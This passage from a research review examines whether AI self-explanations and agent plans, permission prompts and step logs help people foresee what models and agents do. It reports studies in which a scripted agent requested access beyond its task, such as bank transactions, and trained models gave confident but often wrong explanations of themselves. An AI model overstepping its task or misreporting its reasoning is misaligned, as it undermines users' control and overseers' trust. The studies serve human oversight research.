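The large gains should be read cautiously because the prompts printed in the paper don't include the passage. A quoted sentence, or reasoning that refers to the passage, therefore gives the predictor new information, which may include the answer to the next question. Even a randomly chosen sentence added 4.5 points for Llama. In one example, the next question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's earlier reasoning included a remark that the passage mentions no such office, and GPT-5 mini then correctly predicted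 "NA". A user with the document open would already have this information, so would probably gain less.

Reasoning from another model again improved predictions nearly as much as the model's own reasoning. Llama's own reasoning added 24.0 points to predictions of Llama, and Qwen's added 22.8. For all three models, the gain from the best reasoning by another model was within about one point of the gain from the model's own. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller part is specific to the model.

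The results varied considerably with the model making the predictions. When DeepSeek-R1 predicted Llama's answers, reasoning still helped most (17.9 points), but the gain from the most influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9. The two predictors gave the same answer only 29% of the time after reading the same quoted sentences.

The length of the reasoning may explain the apparent conflict with Mayne and colleagues, whose predictors gained less from reasoning than from explanations written for users. Hong and Roth asked for reasoning in a set format and got about 30 to 35 words on average. Mayne and colleagues used raw reasoning that averaged 722 words, while their explanations averaged 135. Both results could hold, since short reasoning may well be more useful than a justification written afterwards even if pages of raw reasoning are less useful than a short explanation.

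### Class names and leaked labels

In *ConSim*, the predictor reads examples of a classifier's outputs, with or without the concepts that explain them, and then predicts its outputs for new texts. Explanations made no clear difference when the labels had their real names, such as "surgeon". Poché and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself rather than using the concepts. When the labels were instead called "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on, explanations clearly helped.

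In September 2026, Poché and colleagues reported problems with both versions in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. With real names, predictors could score above 70% on several datasets from the names alone. Adding concepts generally raised the scores of three of the four predictors by only one to three points, and it lowered the fourth's scores.

Film reviews gave the clearest sign that the predictors were judging the texts themselves instead of predicting the classifier. The researchers had chosen reviews so that the classifier mislabeled about half of them. Given only the label names, every predictor named the review's true label more than 90% of the time and so matched the classifier only about half the time. On other texts too, telling predictors to reproduce the classifier's output even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

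To test the version with hidden names, the researchers made a useless explanation, in which the only concept behind each label is the label's own name. It reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon" but nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons. It scored 2 points higher than the best real method of extracting concepts and 14 points higher than no explanation. Real concepts can also reveal a label's name, as when one method described the dentist label with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". A high score may therefore mean only that the predictor has worked out which label is which.

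These predictors were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering. Stronger ones might be better at keeping their own judgment of a review out of their predictions.

### Whether the criticism reaches the positive result

The specific shortcuts in ConSim would have been of little use to Mayne and colleagues' predictors. On the six datasets with known answers, the models being predicted averaged between 39% and 68% correct, so a predictor could not have done very well just by giving the true answer. The predictors also had no hidden labels to decode. They already knew the model's first answer, and explanations helped them more than was usual in ConSim.

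The wider problem applies because an explanation can raise the score without conveying much about the particular model. Explanations borrowed from other models produced most of the gain, and always predicting no change might have done as well as the predictors did with explanations. Borrowed explanations still have some value, since different models may answer alike for similar reasons. But the gain from them suggests that a user could get most of the benefit from any competent model's discussion of the case.

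The positive result may also be limited to short, structured questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from two Qwen models on transcripts of their behaviour, with five predictors ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The predictors did no better with the explanations than with the transcript alone. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. The paper suggests that a difference in tasks may explain why its results conflict with those of Mayne and colleagues.

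### Testing the stand-ins against people

The most direct check so far is discouraging for the use of language models in place of people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* gave both the same task, and the language models gained more from the explanations. It is also unclear which model should stand in for a person when the predictors differ as much as GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 do. Machine predictions are the right measure if the explanations will be read by another AI system, such as one that monitors the model.

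A small experiment could test whether the main result holds for people. Researchers could give volunteers a sample of Mayne and colleagues' pairs, half of them with a changed answer, and show the explanations to only one group. If people improved as much as the machines did, from about 71% to 81%, roughly 300 independent answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Testing whether a model's own explanation helps people more than a borrowed one would be much harder, because detecting a one-point difference would take about 25,000 answers per group.

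## Software agents that show their plans before acting

Developers turn a language model into an agent by letting it take actions like editing files, clicking through websites or drawing on a design canvas. One request can lead to dozens of actions, and some, such as sending an email, can't be undone. An explanation afterwards may come too late, so developers have looked for ways to show people what an agent is about to do. Researchers have mostly measured whether this improves trust, control and results, and seldom whether people can then predict what the agent will do.

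### Four kinds of disclosure

Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, sort messages about an agent's intentions by what they disclose, when they apply and which sense they use. Their scale for "when" runs from overall goals, through the next few steps, to the immediate action. Four common forms of disclosure, starting with the one that looks furthest ahead, are:

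- a plan to approve, which lists the steps before the agent starts
- a permission request, which stops the agent just before one action, such as a payment, until the person allows it
- a shared workspace, where the person watches the agent's changes appear in a document or canvas they are both using
- a step log, which adds a line of text for each action the agent takes.

A permission request is the most reliable forecast of what an agent will do, but it covers only one action. A plan covers the whole task, but the agent's actions are more likely to differ from it. People who watch the agent's workspace or read its log have to work out the next step themselves.

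### Plan Mode in Excel

Microsoft's spreadsheet agent, Excel Copilot, has a Plan Mode. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes the prototype that Microsoft built before releasing the feature. While Plan Mode is on, the agent can read the workbook but can't change it. If a request is ambiguous, the agent asks questions in the chat. If the user skips a question, the agent makes an assumption and states it in the plan. The plan has at most seven steps of one sentence each, and the user can rewrite, delete or reorder them. The workbook stays unchanged until the user clicks a button to run the whole plan, or just the steps up to a chosen point. A second agent then edits the workbook and marks each step as pending, in progress or done, so the plan also serves as a log.

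To keep plans readable, the researchers told the agent to leave out low-level details. A user who read a step such as "create a table of monthly expenses" would therefore expect a table, but wouldn't know where it would go or which formulas it would contain.

Kumar and colleagues had 24 spreadsheet users do two similar tasks, such as making a household budget and a personal schedule, one with Plan Mode and one without it. Only 10 people changed the first plan they saw, and only 2 edited it directly in its pane, but 14 praised being able to edit or rearrange the steps. On most questions, people preferred Plan Mode. They spent fewer turns refining the finished spreadsheet with it (1.4 versus 2.2), though the whole task took longer (10.4 minutes versus 8.8).

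The study's closest measure of foresight was a final question that asked people to choose between "The spreadsheet was what I was aiming for" and "The spreadsheet outcome was unexpected". Five chose "unexpected" for Plan Mode and four for the ordinary mode. The question doesn't separate expecting a result from wanting it, and 24 people are enough to reveal only a large difference. The drop in refinement may also have little to do with the plan, because Plan Mode may have helped mainly by getting people to tell the agent what they wanted. They answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and 37% of their new requirements emerged in those answers.

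### Plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 248 people used an agent that carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. About half could edit the plan before the agent started. Independently, about half could check each action as the agent proposed it, then approve it, give feedback or specify a different one, which made four groups. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so its success rates are out of date.

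For each plan, people answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted that carrying it out could give a correct outcome. The researchers had deliberately included three flawed plans. The table compares what happened with the answers of the 63 people who could neither edit nor intervene.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
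| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

People trusted almost every plan, whether or not it worked. The currency plan combined two transactions, buying euros and selling dollars, in a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it left one out. Someone reading the plan would reasonably expect both to happen.

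The trip to Japan failed for a different reason. The plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so the plan would have given even a careful reader no warning. Across all groups, 235 of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan still ended in a wrong result.

He and colleagues conclude that plausible plans can mislead people into trusting an agent when it is wrong. The currency task supports this well. Their measure of well-placed trust is less convincing, because it compares people's answers with the quality of the plan instead of the outcome. Trusting the credit card plan therefore counts as a mistake, though that plan usually worked, and trusting the trip plan counts as good judgement, though it nearly always failed.

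Letting people edit plans raised success on the currency task from 0% to between 10% and 13%, because a few people split the faulty step in two. But people also damaged good plans. On the alarm task, the two groups that couldn't edit the plan succeeded 95% and 89% of the time, compared with 75% and 82% for the two that could. Having people check each action had a clear benefit only on the trip task, where success rose from about 5% to about 22% because some people caught the wrong itinerary. Taking part in either stage made people less confident about that stage, and taking part in both increased their workload.

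The yes-or-no question measured whether people expected the agent to succeed, but did not require them to predict its actions. Asking "How many transactions will the agent make?" would have tested whether they foresaw the missing transaction. A questionnaire scale that combined understanding and predictability averaged 3.3 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between groups.

### Watching an agent on a design canvas

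In the first study in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 10 professional designers worked with an agent in the design program Figma. The agent appeared as a character on the canvas, posted short progress messages and added each element in full view. In interviews, all 10 said they could anticipate its next steps. Several noticed before it had finished that it had misunderstood the task. One saw the direction it was taking with the top of a web page and started looking for reference images for the next section.

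These interviews are good evidence that the designers felt able to anticipate the agent and planned their work accordingly. They don't show how often the designers were right, because nobody recorded their predictions and there was no comparison group without the visible steps. One designer said, "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening." That describes understanding the current action, which is easier than predicting the next one. People can also overestimate how well they can predict. Those who had watched HERB's arm felt confident about new positions, even though their predictions for those positions had not improved.

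The agent couldn't anticipate the designers either. It couldn't tell their edits from its own, and sometimes undid or misread them. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening. Son and colleagues then built a version called Cleo that tracked who had changed what, and studied 12 designers as they made 255 requests. In about 30% of these, the designers neither intervened nor watched the agent work, so its visible steps could not have helped them. In 11%, they noticed it taking the task in a direction they hadn't intended. That figure roughly indicates how often the agent surprised them, but it excludes any unintended changes in direction they didn't notice.

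Designers also learned about the agent by watching it. When they didn't know how well it could handle a kind of task, many watched from start to finish without intervening, even when they saw a reason to. To test what the designers had learned, the researchers could stop a recording just before an action and ask them what the agent would do next. The agent in the first study chose from 38 Figma operations, so lucky guesses would be rare.

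### Asking permission

Coding agents such as Claude Code can ask for approval before they run a command or change a file. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use such agents and surveyed another 115. The practitioners understood the agents mainly through what they could see and review, such as changed files and logs. They were less sure what data an agent used and what it did in the background. The researchers relied on the practitioners' own accounts of their understanding and did not test it by asking them to predict what an agent would do.

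In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested permission requests on 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a scripted agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task they had given it. For example, the agent asked to read their bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the excessive actions, even though each request described the action in plain language.

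This doesn't necessarily mean they had stopped reading. One of the excessive actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea. Without that call, the approval rate falls to 32%. The money and messages were also imaginary, so people had little reason to be strict.

Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the action came up, although rules that forbid some actions in advance could make an agent more predictable. In this group, 60% of the excessive actions went ahead. Yan also asked people to rate how predictable the agent was and found no reliable difference between the rules and the other permission designs. Nobody had to predict an action, though Yan could easily have tested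 this by asking people, before each request, whether they expected the agent to request anything beyond the task.

### Why a plan can be a poor forecast

An agent may have to change its plan. According to *Sidekick* (2026), agents that operate a computer's screen repeatedly choose actions from screenshots. If an unexpected dialog box appears, the planned click may no longer make sense. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent was given a plan and told to follow it closely but adapt it to the current screen when necessary. An agent that never adapted would be easier to predict but would fail more often.

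An agent can at least show people when its plan changes. Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) built *Plover*, an agent that keeps its plan on the screen and shows any revision to the remaining steps. Working alone, it fell short on 26 of 38 difficult computer tasks, and in 12 of those 26 its actions drifted off course over several steps. One of the researchers then helped it through the same 26 tasks, making about two corrections per task, and it did better on 23. Some of this improvement may come from simply trying again, since Plover completed 12 of the 38 tasks without help even though an earlier test had recorded all 38 as failures for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

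The helper was an expert who knew the system, so the result doesn't show that ordinary users would anticipate the drift. In an earlier study with a prototype, six people with experience of such tools struggled to picture what a plan would involve before the agent ran it. Venkatesan and colleagues also scored plans in five other scenarios by comparing them with recorded reference sequences. Those scores measure how good the plans were, but not how often the agent followed them.

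A plan can also leave out side effects. In Yan's simulated day, a plan with the step "prepare a travel budget" would have been accurate without mentioning the bank transactions. Listing every file the agent will open and every service it will contact would avoid this but make the plan much longer. Some participants in the study by He and colleagues already found the plans too detailed.

People may approve a plan without checking it. One participant in He and colleagues' experiment found planning hard and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Counting approvals doesn't reveal how common this is, because the 14 people who left the first plan unchanged in Kumar and colleagues' study may have read it and liked it.

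There is better evidence on how people check finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made a mistake the automatic checks didn't catch. People missed the mistake in 43 of 71 tasks, even though the instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions. In 79% of those cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The study didn't test whether people could anticipate the agent's actions, but the same habits could affect how people read plans.

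Seeing the agent fail made people more careful only briefly. When the hidden mistake came right after a task with an obvious failure, people found it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they found it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and some tasks were harder than others, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If people read plans the same way, even one good plan after a bad one could make them careless about the next.
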